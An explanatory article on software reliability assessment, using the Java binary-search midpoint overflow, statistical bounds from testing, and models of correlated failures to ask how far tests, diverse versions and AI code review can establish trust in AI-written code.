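# Can testing, redundancy and review make AI-written software trustworthy without proofs?

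## What it means to trust software, and the ways to check it

Software verification means checking whether a program does what it should. Programmers mostly do this by running the program on chosen inputs (testing), having a colleague read the code (review), and watching what happens once people use it. Where a failure would be serious, engineers sometimes add redundancy, which means building several versions and comparing their outputs. For nearly all software in use, the evidence that it works is of this kind. A small part also has a formal proof, which is a machine-checked argument that the program meets its specification on every input the specification covers. The specification is a statement, formal or in plain language, of what the program should do.

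These habits developed around human programmers. As of late 2026, AI models write a large share of new code, and often the tests and reviews too, so it matters how much of the old evidence still applies.

### One line of code with a fault in it

Binary search finds an entry in a sorted list by looking at the middle entry, throwing away the half that cannot contain the wanted one, and repeating. Each round needs the midpoint between two positions. In the language Java the obvious function for this is:

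```
int midpoint(int low, int high) {
    return (low + high) / 2;
}
```

If the specification is to return the number halfway between any two positions with 0 ≤ low ≤ high, rounded down, the function does not meet it. A Java `int` has 32 bits and a largest value of 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647. If the sum of low and high exceeds that limit, it overflows, which in Java means that it wraps round to a negative number, and the function returns half of that negative number. For example, if low and high both equal 1,073,741,824, the function returns −1,073,741,824 instead of 1,073,741,824.

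The mistake in the code is a fault (or bug, or defect). The wrong result it causes on some input is a failure. A fault can sit in a program for years without causing a failure, and this one did. Bloch (2006) reports in *Extra, Extra* that the computer scientist Jon Bentley published a binary search with this midpoint in a well-known 1986 book, after proving it correct and testing it, and that nobody caught the fault for two decades. Bloch had put the same line into Java's standard library, and about nine years passed before it broke somebody's program. The sum overflows only in arrays of roughly a billion entries or more, which were inconceivable in the 1980s but common at Google by 2006. The code's operational profile, meaning how often each kind of input occurs in real use, had changed while the code stayed the same.

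### What five checks do with that line

A unit test runs a small piece of a program on an input that somebody chose and compares the result with the expected one. For example, the midpoint of 2 and 8 should be 5, and the function returns 5. Coverage is the share of a program's lines, branches or conditions that a set of tests executes, and this single test already gives full coverage because the function has only one line. The mutation score is the share of small, deliberately inserted faults that the tests detect. It is also high here, because the test fails if the plus is changed to a minus or the 2 to a 3. Both measures show how thoroughly the tests exercise the existing code, but the fault lies in a limit that does not appear in the code. A tester who tries the largest permitted positions finds it at once. Testing every input is impractical even for this function, because about 2.3 billion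 billion pairs satisfy the specification's condition, and a machine running a billion tests a second would need 73 years to try them all.

Fuzzing means running a program on many generated inputs and watching for crashes or other plain signs of error. If a fuzzer draws its pairs evenly from the permitted range, about half of them overflow, so it triggers the fault almost immediately. It may still report nothing, because the Java function returns a negative number instead of crashing. The fuzzer lacks a test oracle, which is whatever decides whether a program's output on a test is right. In the unit test, the oracle was a person who knew that 5 lies halfway between 2 and 8. A fuzzer needs an oracle that works on inputs nobody has looked at, and here a simple rule is enough: the result must lie between low and high. (Programmers call a test of such a general rule a property test.) Fuzzing the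 complete binary search instead of the midpoint function makes the fault easier to detect but harder to trigger. The negative midpoint becomes an array index and Java stops with an error that any fuzzer would detect, but this happens only on an array of a billion entries, and fuzzers mostly generate small inputs.

A reviewer reads the line and compares it with what it ought to do. The line is the schoolbook formula for an average, and Bentley's book describes it the same way, so most readers would approve it. Approving code that is wrong is a false acceptance. Someone who has met the overflow before will spot it in seconds, so the value of the review depends heavily on what the reviewer knows, and experts have gaps too. Bloch's post about this fault originally gave a repair for C and C++ that relied on behaviour the language standard does not guarantee. An engineer at Nokia pointed this out,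 and Bloch corrected the post in February 2008, some twenty months after it appeared.

A second version of a function can serve as an oracle, so nobody has to work out the right answers. Another programmer writes the function separately, perhaps as `low + (high - low) / 2`, and a script compares the two versions on many inputs. Their outputs differ once the numbers are large enough for `low + high` to overflow. Programmers call this a differential test when it happens before release. In N-version programming, several versions run side by side in service and the output is chosen by vote. The comparison misses the bug if the second programmer also writes `(low + high) / 2`, as Bentley and Bloch both did. They were hardly independent, since Bloch had attended Bentley's first algorithms lecture as a student and admired the book. Versions have correlated failures when they fail together more often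 than chance would predict, and comparing them can't detect an error when both give the same wrong answer.

A single proof covers all the permitted pairs. Somebody writes the specification in a formal language, and a tool tries to prove that the code meets it. If the tool treats `int` as a 32-bit number, the proof fails at the addition. The documentation of SBV, a programming library that passes such questions to an automated solver, includes this midpoint calculation as an example, and the solver reports an addition overflow. With `low + (high - low) / 2`, the proof succeeds for the specification above. It would fail if the specification also allowed negative numbers, because given −2,000,000,000 and 2,000,000,000, the repaired line returns −2,147,483,648 in Java instead of 0. So whether a line contains a fault depends partly on its specification. A proof also depends on how accurately it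 describes the machine. Bentley's formula is correct for the whole numbers of mathematics, which have no upper limit, and Bloch concluded from the episode that a program still needs testing even after it has been proved correct.

Tests and proofs can establish different things. In a binary-search quiz in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, readers see several faulty versions and can show that each is wrong by finding one input on which it fails. To show that the correct version has no such input, they need an argument.

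### How much trust a use requires

A program is trustworthy for some use when there is good evidence that it will fail rarely enough, and harmlessly enough, for that use. The same code can meet that standard in one program and fall far short of it in another. If the midpoint calculation in a binary search overflows in a web shop's search box, a customer sees an error page and tries again. In a flight computer programmed in C, the same overflow could make the program read an unrelated piece of memory and act on it.

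Seemann (2026), in *Releasing AI-generated software*, divides errors by whether anyone can fix them afterwards. An apology or a refund is enough to settle a misaligned button or a wrongly applied discount. Seemann's examples of errors that can't be fixed include those in the Mars Climate Orbiter, a spacecraft lost at a cost of 327.6 million dollars, and the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients fatal overdoses because of a timing fault in its software. Many failures fall in between, such as a missed flight, an incorrect tax bill or a cancelled insurance policy.

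Scale matters along with severity. If a web page fails once in a million views and gets ten million views a day, ten people a day see an error, and no one would delay a release over that. If a flight computer fails dangerously once in a million hours, an airline fleet that flies 100,000 hours a day would have such a failure every ten days. Aviation therefore needs failure rates so much lower than this that testing alone can hardly demonstrate them. Whether AI-written software can be trustworthy without proofs may well depend on whether it runs a web page or an aircraft.

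### How much code AI now writes

Nobody has measured the share of code that AI writes across the whole industry, and the published figures count different things. According to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026), AI generated 75% of new code at Google as of April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn, and engineers approved the code.

Coding agents are AI models with tools that write, run and revise code with little human help. In *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, Rojas (2026) reports that they wrote the first draft of more than 40% of pull requests on GitHub in September 2026, up from 17% in March. A pull request is a proposal to merge a change into a project, and GitHub is the largest platform for hosting code. The figures come from GitHub's annual report, *Octoverse* (2026), and count only agents that GitHub could detect,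 so the true share is probably higher. However, people may rewrite these drafts before merging them, and pull requests range from a few lines to thousands.

JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) reports a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers. On average, they said agents alone wrote 47% of their code in the previous month, while they wrote 38% with AI assistance and 27% unaided. The shares add up to more than 100% because respondents picked ranges. Answers varied widely. About 22% of developers let agents write more than 80% of their code, while those who work mainly in C and C++ still write 38% of theirs by hand.

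Code review is also starting to move from people to AI. Usually one person writes a change and another reviews it, which helps largely because two people tend to misunderstand different things. Osmani (2026), in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, reports that Anthropic's model Claude now both writes and reviews roughly 90% of the code on the team behind Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, says the team aims for the least human review time that does not raise the number of incidents or reverts (changes that somebody later has to undo). InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) relays the team's admission that none of its members has a complete mental picture of the program.

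The reviewing copy of the model starts with a fresh context, so it does not inherit the reasoning that led to the writing copy's mistake, but both copies have the same training. This hardly matters for the midpoint fault, because programmers have discussed it in public for twenty years and any current model's training data almost certainly covers it. Shared training is more of a concern for less well-known faults. If a model tends to misread a certain kind of requirement, it may write code based on that misreading, write tests that expect the wrong result, and then approve both.

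### Three questions about the checks

Tests, fuzzers and reviewers can each be judged individually by the share of faults they detect, and reviewers also by how often they wrongly accept code. Human reviewers' performance can be improved on. Seemann, an old-school programmer, first asked how anyone could vouch for code they had not read, but on reflection he concedes that reading it was never foolproof.

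A second check helps more when it misses different faults from the first. Two reviewers who each overlook one fault in ten will together overlook one in a hundred if their oversights are unrelated, but still one in ten if they coincide. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a programmer's blog post, provides a small piece of evidence. In paddo's own logs, a second, different model reviewed 51 changes that Claude had already passed and found a serious bug in 29 of them. Claude's approval had left many bugs to find in this one person's work, but a second look by Claude itself might also have found some of them, so it remains open how much of the gain came from using a different model.

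It is unclear whether the checks can keep up with the volume of code. Developers on GitHub merged 1.3 billion pull requests in the year to September 2026, against 402 million two years earlier. Agents' pull requests are also somewhat more likely to touch several files (87%, compared with 79% of the rest). Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms as they adopted AI coding tools at different times. Agents made coding more productive, but review held back part of the gain because each change took longer to review, drew more comments and was sent back for revision more often. AI reviewers do not tire, and InfoQ mentions a pull request at Anthropic that went through more than fifty rounds of review in one night. According to paddo, the number of changes merged into Claude Code more than doubled from June to September 2026, while the share that had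 to be reverted fell by over 40%. But the revert rate leaves out faults that nobody has noticed, and the midpoint fault went unnoticed for nine years.

People give four main answers to these questions. Seemann argues that a process run entirely by AI only has to be better than the human one it replaces, and sees no inherent barrier to that. Others would trust AI-written code if the checks differ in kind, using models from different makers, mechanical oracles such as fuzzers and comparisons, and human review of the riskiest changes. A stricter group holds that when lives depend on the software, only proofs can provide enough evidence, however much it is tested and reviewed. The fourth answer, close to the one Bloch gave in 2006, is that even proved software needs testing, because the specification or the description of the machine may be wrong.

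## How much reliability testing can demonstrate

The view that lives should not depend on software without proofs rests largely on a simple calculation of the highest failure rate that is plausible for a program after it passes a given number of tests. The calculation holds if each test input is drawn at random from the operational profile, no test affects another, the oracle is right, and nobody changes the program.

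### The 3/n rule

Suppose that a program fails on a share p of the inputs it meets in real use. A single random test then passes with probability 1 − p, and n tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, a long run of passes would be very lucky. Statisticians usually dismiss any value of p that would make the run less than 5% likely, so the largest value they still allow satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

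Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability, is about 3/n. After 1,000 tests with no failures, for example, the program might still fail in up to 3 of every 1,000 uses. The 99% bound is about 4.6/n, so showing the same bound with 99% confidence takes only about 50% more tests.

Showing that a program fails less than once in 10,000 uses takes about 30,000 passing tests, or a little over eight hours at one test a second. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports that British nuclear guidelines of the time did not let anyone assume a failure rate below one in 10,000 uses for safety-critical software.

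Users can also supply the evidence. If a web page with ten million views a day goes a day without a failure, its failure probability per view is probably below 3 in ten million. That is reliable enough for most web pages, but the evidence comes only after release, and somebody has to notice when a page is wrong.

### One failure in a billion hours

For a program that runs continuously, hours of operation take the place of tests. The usual requirement for the critical functions of an airliner is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, Littlewood and Strigini point out, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating the figure takes 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one machine or 340 years on a thousand. The certification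 guidelines of the time set no numerical target for software faults, because no available method could show that a program met one.

Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli (1993), reached the same conclusion that year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their example is a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, the average time to failure is 10 billion hours. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure, and Butler and Finelli thought budgets would rarely allow more than ten copies.

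They also tried two shortcuts. One was to extrapolate from how fast a program improves as programmers remove its faults. In one experimental program the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to under 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. For the six programs in the experiment the figure ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Testing tends to find the frequent faults first, so each further repair takes longer and lowers the failure probability less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

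The other shortcut is to test faster than real time, which works for some programs. It saves little time for a flight control program, which reads its inputs at least ten times a second. But if each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli calculate that 1.3 years of testing would be enough for a program that has to act once a day, and 16 days would be enough for one that acts once a month. They add that somebody or something must also check each answer, which often takes longer than running the program.

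A passenger might ask a more direct question: if the program has run for t₀ hours without failing, how likely is it to run for another t? Littlewood and Strigini answer this with Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor states a belief about the failure rate beforehand (the prior) and updates it as evidence comes in. If every failure rate λ seems equally plausible at first, then after t₀ hours without failure the belief in λ has the density t₀e^(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of surviving t more hours, e^(−λt), over that density gives

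t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀ this is one half. After a long run without failures, the odds of another run as long are therefore only even, and anyone who wants to be 95% sure of one more year needs 19 good years first. The 3/n rule follows from the same density, which leaves a 5% chance that λ exceeds 3/t₀. A more favourable prior gives a higher probability, but most of the confidence then has to come from the prior. In one of their examples, an assessor who wants to conclude after 1,000 hours of testing that the program will probably last a million hours must have believed almost as much before the testing began.

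### Confidence that a program has no faults

A prior can also include some probability that the program is perfect, which Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, define as never failing in a way that matters for safety, however long it runs. A perfect program may still have harmless faults. To be 90% sure that a program will survive 10,000 demands (occasions on which it must act), an assessor could show that it fails at most once in 100,000 demands, or could be 90% sure that it is perfect. The advantage of the second approach is that it gives the same confidence for a million demands.

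Failure-free running then strengthens this belief. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, suppose that a program is perfect with probability P and otherwise fails on each demand with some probability q. After n demands without failure, the chance of surviving m more is

[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ]

Because q is unknown, the calculation uses the value that gives the worst result. That value lies somewhere in the middle, since a program with a very large q would have failed already and one with a very small q will probably not fail soon. For a future run as long as the past one, the chance of no failure is then at least 83% if P is 50%, and at least 97% if P is 90%. If P is only 10%, the lower bound is 48%, no better than the even odds that someone with no prior knowledge would give.

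This method of assuming the worst about whatever the assessor cannot state is called conservative Bayesian inference. It is easy to get wrong, because an assumption that seems pessimistic can lead to an optimistic conclusion. For example, if the assessor assumes that a faulty program would fail on half of all demands, a program that passes a few tests will look almost certainly perfect. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that the worst assumption depends on the claim and on the evidence, so an assessor cannot reuse one assumption for every assessment.

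In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) think that something like this explains why aircraft certification works. Test flights before certification may number only a thousand, while the Airbus A320 family had already made more than 62 million flights. But at first a regulator needs confidence only in, say, six months with a small fleet. Six months without relevant failures then supports confidence in a longer period with a larger fleet. Early passengers therefore fly on weaker evidence than later ones. A single relevant failure ends the argument, because it proves that the program was never perfect. They presented this explanation as a theory and proposed experiments to test it.

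The possibility that a system is perfect can also help when that system backs up another. The Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain has a primary protection system with about 100,000 lines of code and a much simpler, hard-wired backup. The primary system was required to fail at most once in 1,000 demands, and no one thought it could plausibly be called perfect. Littlewood and Rushby show that the probability of both systems failing is at most the primary's failure probability multiplied by the probability that the backup is imperfect. If the backup had a 1% chance of being imperfect, the pair would fail at most once in 100,000 demands. Multiplying two ordinary failure rates would not be safe, because both systems may fail on the same difficult demands. This calculation avoids that problem by assuming that an imperfect backup fails every time the primary does.

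### Where the confidence comes from when a model is the author

Littlewood and Rushby treat a program as a random draw from all the programs that a development process might have produced for the same problem. The probability of perfection is the chance of drawing a perfect one. For human teams this is a thought experiment, since a company normally builds a program once, but anyone using an AI model can repeat the draw by having it write the program again.

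Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, tested 16 models on two collections of short programming tasks. They generated several programs per task, normally ten, ran them on the same inputs and looked for disagreements. When two programs disagree, at least one is wrong, so the model's error rate is at least half the rate of disagreement. This method detected about two thirds of the tasks on which a model made errors, with no false alarms. On the rest, the programs agreed even though the model was getting the task wrong. Disagreement should therefore lower confidence in a model's program much more than agreement should raise it.

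A track record is better evidence. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018) calculated how much it adds in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*. In a simplified example, an assessor starts with a 5% doubt that at least nine in ten of the programs produced by a process are perfect. If ten earlier programs have each handled 10,000 demands without failure, the doubt falls to about 2%. Running the same ten programs a hundred times longer makes almost no difference, whereas fifty programs with 10,000 demands each reduce the doubt to 0.05%. These figures assume that an imperfect program fails once in 1,000 demands. If it fails only once in a million, ten programs with 10,000 demands each barely change the doubt.

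An AI model can write thousands of programs in a few weeks, so the many products that Zhao and colleagues found hard to come by are now plentiful. Rare faults still take a long time to appear, though. Ten copies of a program running continuously for six months accumulate about 44,000 hours of use, which will probably not reveal a fault that occurs once in 100,000 hours. By then the company may well have replaced the model. Programs already in use keep their own records, but new ones come from a successor with a different record. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that nobody had a convincing way to measure how similar two development processes are, and a new model with new tools and instructions makes that harder.

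Assessors can carry over part of an old record if they have good reason to think that the new situation is no worse. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) applies this to self-driving cars that have a record from autumn and winter and then have to drive in spring and summer. For a new coding model, the assessor would need confidence that it is no worse at writing this particular kind of program. A higher benchmark score supports that only weakly, because a benchmark is unlikely to detect a fault that occurs once in a million runs. So for now, strong confidence that an AI-written program is perfect has to come mainly from the program's simplicity and from detailed analysis of it. Littlewood and Rushby also list formal proof as suitable evidence, but using one to get past the limits of testing would not avoid the need for proofs.

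### Estimating what a fuzzer has missed

A fuzzer runs until someone stops it, and that person needs to judge what another day of fuzzing would find. Marcel Böhme, who co-wrote the study of disagreeing programs, borrowed a method from ecology, where biologists use the animals they have caught to estimate how many species they have missed. In fuzzing, each input corresponds to an animal, and its species is the behaviour it triggers, such as the path it takes through the code. If f₁ is the number of species that have appeared exactly once in n inputs, the chance that the next input shows something new is about f₁/n.

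Any of the n inputs could have come last. The last input would have shown something new only if no other input had triggered the same behaviour, which is true of exactly f₁ inputs. So if a million inputs have produced 20 paths that occurred only once each, the next input has about a one in 50,000 chance of taking a new path, and another million inputs should reveal at most about 20 new paths. If every undiscovered fault would show up as a new species, that one in 50,000 is also an upper limit on the residual risk, which is the chance that the next input exposes an unknown fault.

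That condition often fails. The midpoint function from the previous section has only one path, so the estimate from a fuzzer that counts paths drops to zero after two inputs, even though about half of all permitted inputs overflow. An estimate of zero is suspect in any case, because n inputs without a failure can only support an upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate.

The estimate also assumes that the inputs keep coming from the same source, but many fuzzers save any input that reaches new code and try variations of it. The variations soon take the same path, so that path no longer counts as seen only once, and the estimate can fall while distant parts of the program remain unexplored. The estimate also applies only to inputs that the fuzzer generates, which may look very different from real ones.

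### If tests cost almost nothing

Since 1993 computing has become far cheaper, and AI models can now write tests in any quantity. Littlewood and Strigini accepted part of this objection when they revisited their argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They said they had never meant to set a fixed numerical limit, and that faster computers make very extensive simulated testing feasible. The main doubt is then whether the oracle and the equipment that runs the tests are trustworthy.

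A rough calculation supports them. If a simulator runs 100 times faster than real time, 100,000 machines can complete 3 billion hours of simulated flight in under two weeks, which is expensive but possible. But the result applies only to the simulated aircraft. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the simulator omits a condition that occurs once in a million flight hours and makes the program fail. This alone adds an expected one failure per 100 million hours, ten times the permitted rate, and simulating more hours would not reduce it.

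Tests that an AI model writes one by one are not sampled from real use, so 30,000 of them do not count as 30,000 random draws, and many may be near copies of each other. An assessor who suspects this can even lose confidence as more tests pass, because repeating one passing case would also produce an endless run of passes. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes this effect and shows that it disappears if the program has some chance of being free of faults.

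An imperfect oracle does little harm if its errors are random. If it misses half of all failures, the bound on the failure rate doubles from 3/n to 6/n, and running twice as many tests restores the original bound. But if the oracle and the code share the same misreading of a requirement, no number of tests will reveal the error.

Records from real use also need an oracle. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that decides whether a self-driving car should intervene, for example by braking. If the car brakes and no crash follows, someone has to work out whether it would have crashed without braking. They also show that if a log records failures without distinguishing missed dangers from false alarms, even an assessor who tries to use it cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic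 conclusions.

With coding agents, the hardest condition to meet may be that the program stays unchanged. A repair can introduce a new and possibly worse fault, and Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to rule this out except to run the repaired program for a long time. Strictly speaking, n goes back to zero after every change. If agents revise a program once a day and 10,000 copies are in use, each version collects at most 240,000 hours, which can show a failure rate below one in 80,000 hours. This is more than enough for a web shop, but a critical aircraft function needs a rate 12,500 times lower. Littlewood and Strigini recommended keeping safety functions in small, separate subsystems. Such a subsystem could keep accumulating hours while agents rewrite everything around it, as long as the rest of the program cannot interfere with it.

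## Why separate programs and separate checks fail together

By the 3/n rule, showing that a system fails less than once in a million uses takes about 3 million passing tests. Suppose instead that three teams each write a version of the program, and that the system fails only if all three versions fail. About 300 passing tests per version can show that each fails at most once in 100 uses. Multiplying these rates gives 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100, or one in a million, but this is valid only if the versions fail independently, so that one version's failure does not make another's more likely. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why nobody should expect independence, even from teams that never communicate.

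### Some inputs are harder than others

Eckhardt and Lee treat each team's version as a random draw from all the programs that programmers might write for one specification, as Littlewood and Rushby later did. The difficulty θ(x) of an input x is the share of these programs that fail on it. If the teams work separately, the draws are independent, so the two versions' failures on any given input x are also independent, and both fail with probability θ(x)².

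In use, nobody knows which input will come next, so the probability of a joint failure is the average of θ² over the operational profile. With E for the average and Var for the variance, which measures how much a quantity varies,

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

E[θ] is the probability that a single version fails, and (E[θ])² is the probability that two versions both fail if their failures are independent. Unless all the inputs that occur are equally difficult, the variance of θ is positive, and two versions fail together more often than independence predicts.

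Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two coins under one of two conditions, picked at random. Each coin shows tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under the other. Overall, each coin shows tails half the time, but both show tails 26% of the time instead of 25%, even though neither coin affects the other.

The effect is small there because 40% and 60% are close. In software the difficulties can differ by a factor of a thousand. Suppose that 1% of inputs have θ = 0.1 and the other 99% have θ = 0.0001. Then

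E[θ] = 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.0001 = 0.001099

(E[θ])² ≈ 0.0000012

E[θ²] = 0.01 × 0.1² + 0.99 × 0.0001² ≈ 0.0001

A single version fails about once in 910 uses. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together once in 830,000 uses, but they do so once in 10,000, about 83 times as often. When one version fails, the input is difficult 91% of the time, so the other version's chance of failing rises from 0.1% to 9%. The second version is still worth having because the pair fails 11 times less often than one version alone, though it would fail 910 times less often if failures were independent.

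Better programmers do not necessarily write programs that fail independently. If every θ in the example were ten times smaller, joint failures would be a hundred times rarer but still 83 times as frequent as independence predicts. That ratio depends on how unevenly failures are spread across the inputs, not on how rare they are.

Eckhardt and Lee had no data on θ, so they tried distributions that seemed plausible. In one, every program handles about 99% of inputs correctly, and no input makes more than 10% of the programs fail. A majority vote among five versions then fails about a hundred times less often than a single version. If the versions failed independently, it would fail more than a hundred thousand times less often. Getting below one failure in a billion takes 17 versions instead of five.

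Voting can even make errors more likely. If 60% of programs get an input wrong, a majority of three versions will get it wrong 65% of the time, and adding more versions pushes this towards 100%. Eckhardt and Lee thought such inputs might be very unlikely, but the midpoint calculation could be an example. If most programmers use the schoolbook formula, most versions will fail on the positions that make it overflow.

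These results are averages over all the pairs that teams might produce. A particular pair may have no failures in common or may always fail together, and a company cannot use the formula to find out which kind it has. Estimating θ requires many separate versions of the same program, which AI models can now supply. In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) generated up to 2,000 programs per model for each of three small problems and concluded that correlated failures remain a problem.

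### Two methods instead of one

In the Eckhardt–Lee model both teams draw from the same collection of programs with the same probabilities. Littlewood and Miller dropped this condition in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989). Their teams use different methods, A and B, which might mean different programming languages or different rules for testing. Each method has its own difficulties, θ_A(x) and θ_B(x), and the probability of a joint failure becomes

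E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The last term is a covariance. It is positive if inputs that are hard for A tend to be hard for B as well, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. When it is negative, A and B fail together less often than independence predicts.

Suppose, in the earlier example, that method B has the same figures as method A, but that none of the 1% of inputs that are difficult for A are difficult for B. The two versions then fail together about once in 4.8 million uses, about one-sixth as often as independence predicts. If just one in a hundred of A's difficult inputs is also difficult for B, this advantage disappears. If half of them are, joint failures are about 41 times as frequent as independence predicts.

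For the covariance to be negative, B's programs must fail less than usual on the inputs where A's programs fail most. Code that looks different, or comes from a different company, may or may not be diverse in this sense. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application, and the only one they cite comes from an experiment they call rather contrived. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, doubt that changing the agent, the model and the programming language amounts to a different method in Littlewood and Miller's sense.

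A second method can help even if the covariance is positive. If a pair of A versions and a pair of B versions are equally reliable, a mixed pair is at least as reliable as either. But if the B versions are much worse, a mixed pair can be less reliable than two A versions. Littlewood and colleagues point out that when three versions vote, mixing methods can lower reliability even if all the methods are equally good on average.

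### Three checks that each miss one fault in five

*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applies the same algebra to checks on a single program. It replaces the inputs with faults and the versions with checks, so that θ_A(i) is the chance that check A misses fault i. Applying the same check twice misses more faults than independence predicts, unless all faults are equally hard to find. Two different checks miss more than independence predicts if the covariance of θ_A and θ_B is positive, and fewer if it is negative. The formulas also work if each fault is weighted by the failures it causes, which matter more to users than the number of faults.

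Take a program with 1,000 faults and three checks that each miss 20% of them. If the misses are independent, 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the faults get through, or 8 of them. Now suppose that one fault in ten is invisible to all three checks, while each still misses 20% on average. Each check then misses 100 invisible faults and 100 of the other 900, which is one in nine. The share that gets past all three is

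0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³ ≈ 0.101

or about 10%, nearly 13 times as much. A fourth check of the same kind would find one more fault and leave 100.

A team could easily underestimate how many faults are left here. The first check finds 800 faults, the second finds 89 more and the third another 10, which leaves 101. But each check finds about a ninth as many as the one before, so anyone who extends the trend will expect only about one to be left. Measuring each check separately doesn't expose the problem either, because each one catches 80% of the faults on its own whether or not the three share a blind spot.

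The miss rates of different kinds of checks can have a negative covariance. Littlewood and colleagues found an example in a railway signalling experiment where students looked for eight planted faults in each of two simulated programs. Their analysis included 27 students who read the code and 36 who ran tests. In one program, the readers missed 44% of the faults on average and the testers 49%, so if their misses were independent, about 22% of the faults would get past one reader and one tester. Multiplying the two miss rates for each fault and averaging the products gives 18%, because the two groups had trouble with different faults. One fault escaped 94% of the testers but only 15% of the readers, and another escaped 81% of the readers but only 28% of the testers. By the same calculation, two readers would miss 25% of the faults and two testers 33%.

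In the other program the covariance was slightly positive, and a reader and a tester together would miss about 20% of the faults, almost exactly the rate expected if their misses were independent. These results come from only sixteen planted faults and a group of students, and nobody applied both checks in sequence. Still, they support combining reading with testing rather than repeating either one.

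### Events that affect everyone at once

Both models assume that the teams work independently. In practice, the teams work from the same specification, receive the same corrections to it and may run the same tests. *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?* (Salako and Strigini, 2013) extends the models to cover this. The original models already account for similar schooling and textbooks, which make certain inputs difficult for every team. A shared event that could have turned out differently, such as how a rule was worded, adds a second covariance term for each input it affects.

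Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that a rule in the specification is so badly worded that half of all programmers misread it, and that otherwise everyone gets it right. Each version then fails on the affected inputs with probability 5%. Two versions fail together with probability 2.5%, ten times the 0.25% expected if their failures were independent.

Contact between teams can still be worthwhile. Correcting an error in the specification removes a fault from every version at once, and running the same tests on all versions improves them and takes little effort. However, *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* warns that testing may also make the versions less diverse. Salako and Strigini report that Boeing decided against separate software versions for its 777 airliner because it thought isolating the developers would do more harm than good.

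### Sources of shared blindness when AI does everything

If AI models write the code, the tests and the reviews, shared blind spots can come from an ambiguous specification, overlapping training data, using one model in several roles, or showing the checker the author's reasoning. Using a different model helps much more with some of these causes than with others.

A different model cannot repair an ambiguous specification. If an online shop's specification grants a discount on orders over 100 euros without mentioning shipping, two models may interpret it differently. Comparing their programs will expose the ambiguity, but somebody who knows the shop's intention still has to settle it. If both models make the same guess, the comparison won't reveal the ambiguity. Rules missing from the specification can go unnoticed in the same way. Zietsman (2026), an independent researcher, gave four AI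 reviewers short functions with planted bugs and no specification. One function broke a rule about which medical codes can serve as a main diagnosis, and all four reviewers missed it in all five attempts.

Using a different model only partly solves the problem of shared training data. Most large models learn from much the same public internet, so they can pick up the same common mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both get a question wrong, they often give the same wrong answer, and that this happens more with more accurate models. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, where 1 would be a perfect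 correlation. It suggests overlapping data, similar training on human feedback and similar architecture as possible causes.

Neither study is about code, but *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found that voting among programs from different models achieved about 44% of the gain that independence would allow, against less than 30% for programs from a single model. A partial improvement can still leave many faults in place. If using different models halved the share of invisible faults in the three-check example to one in twenty, and each check still missed 20% of all faults, about 5.4% of faults would get through all three, nearly seven times the figure for independent checks.

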